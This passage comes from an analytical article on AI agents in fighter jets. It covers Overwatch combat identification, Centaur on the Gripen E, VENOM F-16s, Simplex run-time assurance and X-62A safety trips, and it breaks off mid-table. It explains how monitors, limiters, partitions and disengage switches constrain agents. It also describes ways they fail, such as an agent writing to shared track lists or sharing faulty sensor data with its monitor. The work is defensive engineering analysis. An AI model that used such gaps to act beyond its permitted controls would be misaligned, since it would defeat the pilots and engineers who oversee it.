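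"Control" sounds stricter than "judgment" or "involvement", and campaigners for "meaningful human control" consider the American standard far too weak, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* (2026) notes. But none of these terms specifies whether the pilot must designate each target, how long each consent lasts, or what evidence the display must show. The engineers of an F-35, a Typhoon or a Gripen still have to write those requirements.

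### Project Overwatch

Project Overwatch, which Lockheed Martin announced on 23 February 2026, is the clearest public example of learned software supplying an identification to a fighter pilot. In a test at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, the company presented an F-35's fusion system with a confusing set of inputs, according to Trimble's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID*. The model ran on the jet's own computers.

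Lockheed Martin reported that the model "resolved ID ambiguities among emitters" and was the first tactical AI model to generate an "independent Combat ID" on a pilot's display in flight. The company did not explain "independent", but it most likely means that the model reached its identification separately from the aircraft's existing software. That separation alone would not make the identification independent evidence, because if both programs use signals from the same antennas, a deceptive transmission could cause both to misidentify its source.

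The announcement omits the error rate, the number of emitters, how often the model named a type when it should have answered "unknown", and how the existing software handled the same signals. The company claimed that the model reduced "pilot decision making latency" but did not say by how much. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the company funded the work itself, not through an Air Force contract. The company expects the results to inform "potential integration pathways", so the flight is not evidence that operational F-35s carry the model or that the Air Force has decided to buy it.

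Retraining between flights also needs numerical requirements. If the automated labelling tool mislabels an emitter, the retrained model will learn the mistake. Learning a new class can also make a model worse at telling older classes apart, so testing it only on the new emitter would not be enough. A later section covers who approves a retrained model.

Lockheed Martin's announcement does not mention weapons authority. The statement that the AI cannot control the F-35's weapons comes from the press. Harrison Kass of *The National Interest*, in an article summarised by the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, described the model as an advisory layer with no authority to pull the trigger. This is plausible, since an identification model does not need a connection to the stores management system, but a journalist's description is weaker evidence than a wiring diagram or a test of the data paths. Kass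 also described the model as suggesting targets. This goes further than the company did, because suggesting a target means advising the pilot to attack it, rather than only identifying the kind of radar that is transmitting.

### How often a "hostile" label is right

Error rates matter so much because a model can classify most aircraft and radars correctly and still be wrong about half of those it labels hostile. The following numbers are invented and do not describe Overwatch.

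Suppose 5 percent of unknown emitters are hostile. The model labels 95 percent of hostile emitters "hostile" (its sensitivity), but it also gives that label to 5 percent of the others (its false-alarm rate). Out of 2,000 unknown emitters, 100 are hostile, and the model labels 95 of them correctly. It also labels 95 of the 1,900 non-hostile emitters "hostile", so half of the 190 "hostile" labels the pilot sees are wrong.

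In general, if p is the share of emitters that are hostile, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the probability that a "hostile" label is correct is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The same model gives very different results as p changes:

| Share of unknown emitters that are hostile | Chance that a "hostile" label is correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |

A display that shows a confidence score can hide this problem. If engineers train the model on data in which half the emitters are hostile, it may assign 95 percent confidence to a label that is right only half the time on patrol. Engineers would need to recalibrate it for each theatre, and perhaps for each day of a war, using an estimate of p, which nobody can measure well.

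Improving the model helps, but for 99 percent of its "hostile" labels to be correct when 5 percent of emitters are hostile, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. A useful requirement would therefore state what share of "hostile" labels may be wrong and what mix of emitters testers must use, neither of which "95 percent accurate" specifies.

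Real identification is more complicated than this example. A model may correctly name a type of radar that both sides operate, but the name does not show whose radar it is. Pilots also have other information, such as where the emitter is and how it moves, that can raise or lower the odds before they see the label.

### Nominal and effective decisions

Suppose engineers have proved that an AI cannot arm, aim or release anything. A critic can still argue that the AI may decide who is attacked:

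1. Beyond visual range, the pilot fires because an identification marks the target as hostile.
2. The AI supplies that identification.
3. The pilot lacks the time or the means to check it.
4. If a person always acts on an input that they cannot check, whatever produces the input effectively makes the decision.
5. So the pilot makes the decision nominally, by pressing the button, and the AI makes it effectively.

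The first premise is true of much of modern air combat, although pilots also weigh orders, the target's behaviour and what a controller tells them. The second isn't yet true of the F-35 in service, as far as Lockheed Martin's announcement shows. It would be if the model's label replaced the others on the display or if pilots stopped consulting them.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the situation. Two aircraft 40 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,000 knots have almost two and a half minutes before they meet, which can be enough time to question a controller or try another sensor. A missile fired from 20 kilometres away at 1,000 metres per second arrives in 20 seconds. Lack of means can be a harder problem than lack of time, because even a pilot with ten minutes to spare cannot correct the label without a second source of information.

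Testers can measure how well the fourth premise holds by putting pilots in a simulator, giving them some wrong "hostile" labels, and counting how many they reject. If pilots reject none, their consent provides no protection against this kind of error. If they reject 80 percent of the 95 false alarms in the example above and fire on all 95 correct labels, then 19 of their 114 shots are at the wrong target. That is about 17 percent, compared with 50 percent if they reject none. A later section covers experiments on over-reliance that bear on what rejection rate to expect.

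This argument also applies to the older software that pilots have relied on for decades to identify emitters. Few pilots could check a threat library entry in flight, so the problem didn't begin with machine learning. But analysts can look up and correct a library entry, while a learned model has no single entry to inspect. Retraining within minutes also leaves less time to find an error before the next flight.

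*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Under the 2023 directive, the whole system counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot selects the target, however little the pilot knows.

### Independent sources and rules of engagement

One response is to give the pilot a second source of evidence about another aircraft's identity. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends the aircraft a coded signal, and a valid reply is strong evidence that it is friendly. The lack of a reply is weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder and an airliner has no military codes. An infrared image, a controller with a separate radar, or a record of where the aircraft took off can also help.

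Suppose the pilot in the base-rate example has a second source with the same error rates as the AI, and that the two sources' errors are independent. If the pilot fires only when both indicate "hostile", about 90 of the 95 correct labels remain but only about 5 of the 95 wrong ones, so 95 percent of the remaining labels are correct. However, the pilot also holds fire on about 10 of the 100 hostile emitters instead of 5.

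The benefit of a second source depends mostly on its independence from the AI. If the second source repeats half of the AI's false alarms, perhaps because it uses the same antenna data, only about 66 percent of the "hostile" labels they agree on are correct. Fusion software can make this overlap hard to notice by merging several reports into one icon. A requirement for two sources therefore has to specify which sensors each may use, and the display has to show the two sources separately.

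Two sources can also be wrong together for ordinary human reasons. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. Electronic interrogation had failed to identify the helicopters as friendly, and the lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi ones when he flew past to look. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a similar failure on the ground in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the target was hostile, and two American soldiers were wounded after he authorised his platoon to fire.

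Ramos thinks AI could have helped him by flagging contradictions between the inputs. A model like Overwatch's could show the pilot that the radar signal suggests one type of aircraft and the flight path another, instead of resolving the ambiguity into one label. This would let the pilot keep checking the identification, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that Lockheed Martin advertises.

Rules of engagement are a second way to address the problem. Commanders can forbid pilots from firing on the basis of an AI identification alone, or require a controller's permission for any shot beyond visual range. They can also tighten the rule where airliners fly and relax it where none do, which makes sense because the reliability of a label depends on the share of emitters that are hostile. Such a rule works only if pilots know which identifications came from the AI and have another source to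 consult. When they have neither, the rule amounts to an order not to fire, and commanders will be under pressure to drop it if they are losing aircraft.

Consent is meant to make someone answerable as well as to catch errors. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own, but he had been able to question his men before he gave the order. It would be much harder to justify holding a pilot responsible for a label the pilot couldn't question.

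### Whether combat will become too fast for consent

Some military planners expect the pilot's consent to become impractical. Semafor's report on Overwatch suggested that AI's faster reactions may one day make a human in the loop untenable. The Pentagon's April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine goes further. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), the revision anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, and warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

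The argument from speed is convincing for defence against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person can mean losing the aircraft. Directive 3000.09 already covers this case by exempting supervised defensive systems. In a long-range attack, the pilot may have minutes, most of them spent identifying the target. Removing the button press would save perhaps a second without making the identification more reliable. If half of the "hostile" labels are wrong, firing on them automatically would direct half of the attacks at the wrong aircraft.

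An opponent who removes people from the decision may still gain an advantage by shooting first and accepting the mistakes. No improvement to the cockpit display removes this competitive pressure. Ramos opposes removing people from lethal decisions but accepts that autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace, where there is little clutter to confuse the sensors. However, detecting an aircraft in an empty sky is easier than determining whose it is, and Lockheed Martin built Overwatch because identification is difficult.

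### Automated gun aiming

Steering the aircraft also aims its gun, so software that steers can take over part of the shot without identifying anything. How the trigger works then determines what the pilot's consent covers.

| Trigger logic | What the computer decides | What the pilot consents to |
|---|---|---|
| The gun fires whenever the pilot pulls the trigger | Where the nose points | Firing at the chosen target now |
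| The pilot holds the trigger, and the gun fires when the aim is good | Where the nose points and when the gun fires | Firing at the chosen target at some moment during the hold |
| The pilot holds the trigger, and the computer may switch targets | Also which target to fire at | Firing at whatever the computer selects during the hold |

The first two designs are semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, because the pilot selects the target and the directive allows the system to time the shot. The second works like the old bombing mode. The third would be autonomous unless the pilot had first selected a specific group of targets and the computer attacked only those targets.

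The phrase "automated gun aiming" fits every row of this table, so it is not enough to place the F-16 trials reported in 2023. Placing them requires knowing whether the pilot had designated the target, whether the pilot's pull or the computer's signal started the gun, and whether releasing the trigger stopped the gun at once. A statement that the pilot "kept control of the trigger" would not be enough either, since the pilot holds the trigger in all three designs.

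In the first design, the aiming software sends commands only to the flight controls, so engineers can leave it with no path to the stores management system. In the second, its signal has to reach the gun, so engineers must add an interlock that blocks the signal unless the pilot is holding the trigger, and test the interlock with the software sending "fire" continuously.

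## Separating the AI from controls it may not use

An interlock blocks a dangerous command that software has already sent. Engineers can often go further and build the aircraft so that the command has no path to the device. If no wire, data bus or intermediate computer carries messages from the AI to the landing gear, the AI cannot lower the gear. Engineers do not have to predict the AI's outputs to know this, and the limit still holds after they retrain the model.

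Engineers still have to find every path, including the indirect ones, which was easier in older aircraft. As Rushby explains in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, designers traditionally gave each automated function, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle, its own computer system. The functions exchanged little except sensor and control data, so a fault in one could not easily spread to the others. Newer aircraft run many functions on shared computers, so designers have to recreate in software the separation that individual computers once provided.

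### Partitions, one-way links, limiters and switches

Partitioning divides one computer among several programs. The operating system gives each program its own area of memory, and the processor blocks any attempt to write outside it. Each program also gets a fixed share of time. For example, the AI might get 30 milliseconds of every 100. If it has not finished by then, the operating system suspends it and starts the next program on schedule. A crash or an endless loop in the AI therefore cannot stop the program that draws the pilot's artificial horizon. Processors with several cores weaken this guarantee, because programs on different cores compete for the same memory and can slow each other down. Partitioning also does not catch a wrong answer that arrives on time and in the right format.

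A one-way link lets the AI receive data without sending any back. In the strictest version, the sending computer has a light source, the AI's computer has a detector, and no fibre runs in the other direction. The AI's computer cannot send anything back along that link, even if its software fails or an intruder takes it over. The sending computer also gets no confirmation that its data arrived, and the AI cannot request another radar scan. This suits a model that only identifies emitters and shows the result on its own display. An agent that flies the aircraft needs a return path, so engineers try to give it only one and check everything sent along it.

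A limiter on that path caps the size of each command. If the AI requests a command u and the cap is L, the limiter passes on

max(−L, min(L, u))

A limiter that caps roll rate at 20 degrees per second reduces a faulty request for 200 to 20. Engineers usually also cap how fast the command can change, so that the AI cannot switch between full left and full right many times a second. The limiter prevents a sudden extreme command from damaging the aircraft or injuring the pilot before anyone can react. It has to run outside the AI's partition, or the same fault could disable both. However, it does not stop small errors from accumulating. An aircraft descending at an angle of one degree at 250 metres per second loses about 1,300 metres in five minutes, even if every command is small.

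Finally, a disengage switch lets the pilot cut the AI off from the controls. The switch should not depend on the AI's own software, since a frozen program won't process a stop command. A safer design runs the AI's commands through a relay that stays closed only while it has power. Pressing the switch or losing power opens the relay, and the ordinary controls take over. This prevents a software fault from locking the pilot out, although the pilot still has to notice the problem in time, which a later section covers. The change also has to be smooth, because if the AI is holding a 5 g turn while the stick is centred, switching instantly to the stick's command would jolt the aircraft.

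### Two earlier cases: NASA's F-15 and the U-2

NASA limited the commands of a learned controller long before the current programmes began. In the 2000s its researchers tested the Intelligent Flight Control System, which was meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable, on an F-15 with canards (extra control surfaces ahead of the wings). A conventional control law calculated the main commands, and a neural network added corrections based on the difference between the aircraft's actual and intended responses. The network kept adjusting its weights in flight, so nobody could test its final version beforehand.

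NASA ran the network on a research computer, separate from the F-15's flight-control computers, and passed its corrections through a "floating limiter." Corrections could vary freely within a narrow window. The window could move only slowly, so the network could build up a large correction over time but not apply one suddenly. If its output stayed outside the window too long, the system could switch the network off.

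The researchers then simulated a jammed tail surface. Engaging the network generally improved the aircraft's pitch response, but pilots tended to set off a rolling oscillation as they tried to correct its movements. The limiter was a sensible defence against a broken network suddenly producing an extreme command, but a limiter of this kind lets through moderate commands, which can build up into an oscillation that the network and the pilot create together.

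On the U-2 flight in December 2020, the U.S. Air Force restricted which devices the AI software, ARTUµ, could use. Will Roper, then the service's acquisition chief, compared the design to a breaker box. ARTUµ had complete control of the radar, but the breakers for the aircraft's other subsystems were off, so a mistake in scheduling the radar could not affect the flight controls. Operators could choose a different combination of breakers for another mission.

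ARTUµ had very broad authority over the radar. Roper wrote that the pilot could not override its choices between searching for missile launchers and protecting the aircraft. On a real mission with the same design, a pilot who suspected that the software was neglecting enemy fighters could not have corrected it. Software breakers also need checking before each mission, because one wrong setting can connect the AI to a device it should not reach. A physical gap is the better choice for anything the AI should never use, because a configuration error cannot close it.

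### The Gripen E and Centaur

Saab built separation into the Gripen E mainly to make upgrades cheaper. Aviation Week's *Adaptable Software At Heart Of Future Gripen* reports that in a fully integrated system, even a minor code change could affect safety-critical functions, so the manufacturer often has to recertify the software after adding a small feature. Saab's applications run as separate components, much like virtual machines, on platform software that connects them to the hardware. Saab describes about 10 percent of the code as flight-critical and 90 percent as tactical, and says it can change the tactical part without recertifying the rest.

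The two parts must meet very different standards. Saab's Johan Segertoft explained in EDR Magazine's *Flexibility* that flight-critical software may have one error in 1,000 years of continuous running (about 8.8 million hours), and that even this error must not cause a catastrophe. No flight-test programme could show that a learned agent meets this standard, so an agent is practical only if the aircraft's safety does not depend on the agent meeting it.

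However, the Gripen's main boundary separates flight-critical software from tactical software, which normally includes targeting and weapons. An agent on the tactical side would be on the same side as the functions that prepare a missile for launch. Keeping the agent away from those functions requires another barrier between tactical applications. An agent that flies the aircraft must also send commands across the main boundary to the flight-critical software, so its safety depends on which messages may cross and how that software handles bad ones.

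The best-documented test of this arrangement is a series of three flights that Saab and Helsing made with Helsing's Centaur in a Gripen E. The flights took place over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June 2025, with funding from FMV, Sweden's defence procurement agency. Once the pilot switched Centaur on, it had "full machine control" to carry out manoeuvres, according to Helsing (2025), and used data directly from the Gripen's sensors. The safety pilot, who was alone in the single-seat aircraft, could take back control at any time.

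On the third flight the opponent was a crewed Gripen D. An airborne radar aircraft supplied both sides with extra target data, and the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle of approach, TWZ reported. In some runs the team cut off the command-and-control data to see how Centaur performed without it.

Centaur only recommended when to shoot. Saab (2025) wrote that the agent "cued the pilot to fire", and the weapons were simulated. Helsing's announcement is less carefully worded. It mentions "fire commands" and describes Centaur as engaging adversaries, but it also makes clear that the commands went to the pilot. By these accounts, only the pilot could fire, but they do not establish that Centaur had no path to the weapons. The flights could not have seriously tested a barrier between Centaur and the weapons because there was no live missile aboard.

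The accounts also conflict about whether Centaur controlled the aircraft. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reported that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that on the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. If the pilot moved the controls by hand, Centaur needed no command path to them, and the flights tested its tactics but not the boundary between it and the controls it may not use. The developers' version is more likely to be right because it is more specific and because Marcus Wandt, a Saab test pilot who flew a Gripen E with Centaur, appears in Helsing's announcement. Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* also describes the aircraft handing control to Centaur, but it relies on a statement from Saab and so does not independently confirm this. Saab also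 has a financial interest because it owns 5 percent of Helsing.

Neither company has described the commands that Centaur could send. It might have given the autopilot a heading and an altitude to follow, or it might have commanded a load factor and a roll rate many times a second. The type of command affects how much harm a bad output could do. An autopilot that receives an absurd heading will still turn gently, whereas an excessive load-factor command sent directly can damage the airframe unless a limiter blocks it.

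One of Saab's own agents has also controlled a Gripen E in long-range combat scenarios, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. AIN reported that Saab wants to run other developers' agents alongside its own and to combine reinforcement learning with large language models. Separation is valuable because the same command paths restrict every agent Saab installs, including one whose inner workings Saab does not know.

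The benefit lasts only as long as the list of paths stays up to date. A Saab executive told Aviation Week that individual countries or even squadrons could add new functions as threats change. A harmless-looking application that forwards data from one program to another might give an agent a new path to a control it may not use. Somebody therefore has to repeat the path analysis after each addition, however small, which uses up some of the time the design saves. Saab's marketing chief, Mikael Franzén, acknowledged that the air force would need to adapt its processes for approving such rapid upgrades.

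### The VENOM F-16s

The VENOM programme is adapting the F-16, which was not designed to be flown by an AI. Engineers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida are fitting six of the jets with the VENOM Autonomy Kit, which connects to the flight controls and mission systems through a new interface. According to DARPA, the programme's manager said the team had automated both the controls and the sensors without changing the jet's core software.

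The VENOM kit includes an auto-throttle, so an agent can control thrust as well as steer. The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026) reports that the F-16's own flight-control computer still moves the surfaces. This is probably the design's most important safety feature, because the F-16's control laws already limit load factor and angle of attack when a human pulls too hard. They should do the same for an agent if its commands enter at the same point as the stick's. Commands that entered further along, near the actuators, could bypass those limits.

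The Air Force planned to check this before flight. In April 2025, King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* described upcoming tests in an F-16 simulator to confirm that the agent could not exceed its limits "regardless of the commands given to it". Such a test should replace the agent with a program that sends the worst commands anyone can think of, since a well-trained agent might never produce them. The announcements of the 2026 flights give no results from the simulator tests.

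In June 2026 pilots flew the converted aircraft to check that it worked safely with the new equipment, and in July they let an agent take control, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. This order is sensible because the agent could not have caused any problem in June. The June flights also tested the equipment in its most common state, installed while a human flies, when a jammed auto-throttle would still be dangerous.

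According to The Aviationist, a squadron commander said in 2024 that the pilot can switch between human and AI control and can also start and stop specific algorithms. Stopping specific algorithms would be useful if an agent flew well but handled the radar badly. No public account explains whether the switch physically disconnects the kit or sends it a message. A switch that physically disconnects the kit would still work if the computer froze, but one that sends a message might not.

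| | Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | VENOM F-16, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent connects | Through the Gripen's existing software | Through an added kit, with the core software unchanged |
| What the agent flew | Long-range combat manoeuvres | The aircraft's flight, in tests without published details |
| Sensors | The agent used their data | The kit can command them |
| How the pilot takes over | By taking back control at any time | By switch |
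| Weapons | Simulated, with firing cues to the pilot | Not described |

Because VENOM leaves the F-16's core software unchanged, much of the evidence behind the ordinary F-16 still applies. But that evidence depends on a human being at the controls. A pilot who moves the stick can also see outside and feel the g-forces, so there was no reason to design the core software to check for commands that no pilot would give. The kit's new interface has to do that checking.

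The missing information about weapons matters more for VENOM than for the Gripen, because the VENOM kit is connected to the mission systems as well as the flight controls. On many fighters, the mission systems include the weapons avionics as well as the radar. An F-16 can have no path from the kit to the stores management system, a path that engineers have blocked in software, or an open path but no missiles on the wings. All three arrangements would be safe in a test over the Gulf of Mexico, but only the first two would still be safe with live weapons aboard.

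### What separation leaves open

An AI with only a one-way link to the display can still influence the pilot's decision to fire. Engineers can prevent a faulty model from hiding a low-fuel message by giving the AI a fixed area of the screen and letting other software draw warnings over it, but this does not stop the pilot from believing a wrong firing cue. Segertoft told TWZ that an agent like Centaur frees the pilot's mind for other things. That is an advantage, but a pilot who is thinking about other things has less attention for checking the cue. Checking is harder still because Centaur both recommends the shot and chooses where the aircraft, and therefore its radar, is pointing.

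An AI can also get around the barriers through shared data. Suppose it is allowed to correct positions in the aircraft's track list. The list controls nothing itself, but other programs use it. After a launch, the aircraft may send a missile updates based on the target's track, so an AI that changes the track also changes the missile's course, without sending the stores management system a message. The usual remedy is to make the AI write to its own list and let critical functions read only the original. Fusion software then has to keep the two lists separate, which loses some of the benefit of fusing them.

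Data can also be wrong before it reaches the AI. A pressure setting that is 10 hectopascals too high makes a barometric altimeter read about 270 feet too high near sea level. An agent that holds 5,000 feet by that altimeter is at about 4,730. A limiter or display that uses the same altimeter reading will not reveal the error, even if it runs on a separate, perfectly partitioned computer. The Centaur runs without command-and-control data tested an easier case, because missing data is usually more obvious than false data, which may look normal.

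The hardest cases involve controls that the AI is supposed to use. An agent with permission to turn and descend can fly into a hillside at 3 g without exceeding a command cap, breaching a partition or reaching a forbidden control. It can also turn across the nose of a friendly aircraft or cross a border. Engineers cannot remove its access to these controls, because it needs them to fly. A fixed cap on commands is not enough either, because a turn that is safe at 20,000 feet can be fatal at 200. The limit has to depend on the aircraft's current state, and something other than the agent has to monitor that state, as the safety trips on the X-62A do.

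## Monitors that switch the AI off at a limit

Run-time assurance uses a separate monitor that watches a controller in flight and overrides it when a limit is at risk. The controller can be almost anything, including a human pilot. The monitor and the recovery it triggers must be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly, even if the controller is too complex for that.

### The Simplex architecture

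The best-known design for run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it, the aircraft needs four components besides its ordinary controls:

- a primary controller that nobody has fully verified, such as an AI agent
- a backup controller that flies a simple recovery, such as a roll to wings level and a climb
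- a monitor that checks whether the aircraft is about to lose its ability to recover
- a switching rule that decides which controller's commands reach the aircraft

Airliners already use a version of these monitors. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, to keep the aircraft within the 747's flight envelope.

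A monitor can work in two ways. Engineers can calculate in advance every state from which the backup can recover, and the monitor then only has to check whether the aircraft is in one of them. This is hard to do for a system with many variables, and the calculation usually leaves out many states that are in fact safe. The alternative is to simulate the recovery during the flight. In each control cycle, perhaps a small fraction of a second long, the computer goes through these steps:

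1. The agent requests a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would be one cycle later if it followed that command.
3. Starting from that predicted state, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre until the aircraft reaches a condition it can hold safely, such as a level circle above the terrain.
4. If the whole simulated path stays within the limits, the switching rule passes on the agent's command. Otherwise it sends the backup's command.

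Suppose the aircraft can recover now. If the agent's command passes the check, the aircraft will still be able to recover one cycle later. If the command fails, the backup takes over while its manoeuvre still works. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle, so the aircraft never enters a state from which it cannot recover. The proof does not depend on how the agent works, so engineers do not have to repeat it after retraining the agent.

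The designers also have to decide when the agent gets control back. If the switching rule returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the agent may head straight for the limit again, and the aircraft will jerk as control passes back and forth between the agent and the backup. A "latched" design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a clear path ahead or a pilot's decision to re-engage the agent. The next section covers filters that avoid the abrupt switch by blending in a correction gradually.

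### When the monitor has to act

A dive towards the ground shows how early the switch must happen. Suppose an aircraft is diving at an angle θ of 30 degrees and a speed v of 250 metres per second, and the backup manoeuvre is a wings-level pull-out at a load factor n of 5. One g of the lift roughly offsets the aircraft's weight and the other four bend its path upwards, so the path is approximately a circle of radius

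r = v² / ((n − 1)g)

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. This gives a radius of about 1,590 metres. Before the aircraft is level, it loses a height of

r(1 − cos θ)

or about 213 metres. A more exact calculation, which allows for the changing effect of weight along the curve, gives about 210 metres.

The recovery starts only after the monitor has detected the problem and the control surfaces have moved. The aircraft is losing 125 metres of height every second, so a delay of 1.5 seconds adds about 188 metres to the height needed to recover, bringing the total to about 401 metres.

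| Speed | Dive angle | Pull-out | Height lost in the pull-out | Height lost in a 1.5-second delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m/s | 5° | 5 g | 6 m | 33 m | 39 m |
| 250 m/s | 30° | 5 g | 213 m | 188 m | 401 m |
| 250 m/s | 30° | 3 g | 427 m | 188 m | 614 m |
| 250 m/s | 60° | 5 g | 796 m | 325 m | 1,121 m |

No single trigger altitude would work for all of these dives. A monitor that always acted at 400 metres would interrupt the shallow dive long before necessary and act about 700 metres too late in the steep one. The monitor therefore has to account for speed, dive angle and available load factor as well as altitude.

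It also has to account for bank angle. An aircraft that is upside down must roll upright before it pulls, or the pull will take it towards the ground. At 90 degrees per second the roll takes two seconds, in which the aircraft loses another 250 metres if the dive stays at 30 degrees.

### What the proof depends on

The proof now depends on the monitor, the backup and the sensor data instead of the agent. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is guaranteed to be safe only if its backup controller and decision module run correctly in every control cycle. The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the monitor needs its own partition, as a limiter does.

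The backup has to work both in the monitor's simulation and in the real aircraft. An aircraft that is carrying heavy stores or has lost speed may not be able to pull 5 g, and the monitor would then switch too late. Long simulated recoveries are less reliable than short ones because small errors in the model or the measurements grow along the predicted path.

Engineers do not always have to verify the backup in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced advance verification with checks during operation. In their design, the backup only proposes a recovery, and the system stores the last proposal that passed the check. If the next proposal fails, the aircraft flies the stored recovery. These checks allowed them to use neural networks to keep groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, even though the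 networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. Their safety proof holds for the F-16 model they used, but a real aircraft may respond differently.

Bad sensor data may be the most serious weakness, because it can make the protection dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation system that causes a recovery system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Designers can add checks for missing signals and impossible values, but a wrong but plausible value will pass them.

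A second sensor helps only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's, as with a pilot's second source of identification. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the Simplex idea to perception software, argues that different algorithms or types of sensor share fewer faults than ordinary backup copies. If an agent and its monitor both rely on an infrared track that shows another aircraft a mile farther away than it is, the agent will fly too close and the monitor will not switch it off.

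Several monitors can also require incompatible recoveries. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, climbing straight ahead may prevent the crash but take it across the geofence. Hobbs and colleagues describe one solution that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, even if the aircraft may then break a less important limit. Another solution searches for a manoeuvre that satisfies every limit, but it is more expensive to develop. Engineers can test separate monitors one at a time, but they have to test the rule that chooses between them in many combinations.

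### The X-62A's safety trips

The U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School uses such a system to fly experimental agents on the X-62A. According to The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. This protects against sudden faults better than a disengage switch, because nobody has to notice the problem and press the switch.

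The stabilisation step gives the safety pilot a little time. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, described it as disconcerting, because after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better". An aircraft that is rolling or descending fast cannot stop doing so instantly, even when the recovery is working. This delay is another reason to set the trip some distance inside the real limit.

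Engineers proved the trips in the late 1990s, when the aircraft was being used to test experimental flight-control schemes. In 2022 the Air Force gave the aircraft more computing power and the ability to run machine-learning models, but did not change the trips. This was a sound decision, because a new version would have needed its own evidence just when the team was about to depend on it most.

Gray told The Air Current that every flight test with the agents had been "low risk", although he also called the agents "completely unproven robots". The two descriptions are compatible because Gray defined "low risk" to mean that the test as a whole was no riskier than normal F-16 flying. As in Valpiani's argument for flying immature agents, the evidence for this had to come from the trips, the safety pilot and the test procedures, not from the agent. Normal F-16 flying is a fairly undemanding standard,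 since it includes mock dogfights and has killed many pilots.

Even with a monitor, the risk depends on how good the agent is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor fails to switch the agent off once in every 100,000 times it should. If the agent needs switching off five times per flight, the monitor would fail about once in 20,000 flights; at 50 times per flight, it would fail about once in 2,000. Hobbs and colleagues likewise regard run-time assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety that still requires some confidence in the primary controller.

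The trips can also protect only against dangers that their limits describe. Limits on load factor, angle of attack or roll rate, for instance, do not prevent a collision with another aircraft unless the monitor also tracks that aircraft's position. Test teams have to cover such cases by other means, such as agreed separation distances, a watchful safety pilot or additional monitors.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

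The most widely used system of this type on fighters was built to protect pilots from their own errors. An undamaged F-16 can hit the ground because its pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the U.S. Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people. Warnings alone are not enough, because an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them.

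The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, combines satellite positioning with a digital map of terrain heights. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. If that path comes too close to the terrain, Auto GCAS takes control, rolls the F-16 to wings level and pulls 5 g. It ends the recovery as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. In Simplex terms, the pilot is the unverified primary controller.

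Fighters can rely on this one manoeuvre because they climb well. Slower aircraft need more options, typically a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right, according to *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's description of an open-source version for civil aviation. A single manoeuvre is easier to test and more familiar to pilots, but in a narrow valley it may be worse than a turn.

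In a round of flight tests at Edwards Air Force Base, the team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, some over the canyons of the Sierra Nevada, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force began installing the system in its F-16s in 2014.

One of the best-documented saves by Auto GCAS came in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, who was in another aircraft and could not move the student's controls, ordered him three times by radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

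### Do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions

The designers of Auto GCAS put its requirements in order of priority, and preventing collisions comes last. Hobbs and colleagues give examples of each requirement, including these:

| Priority | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
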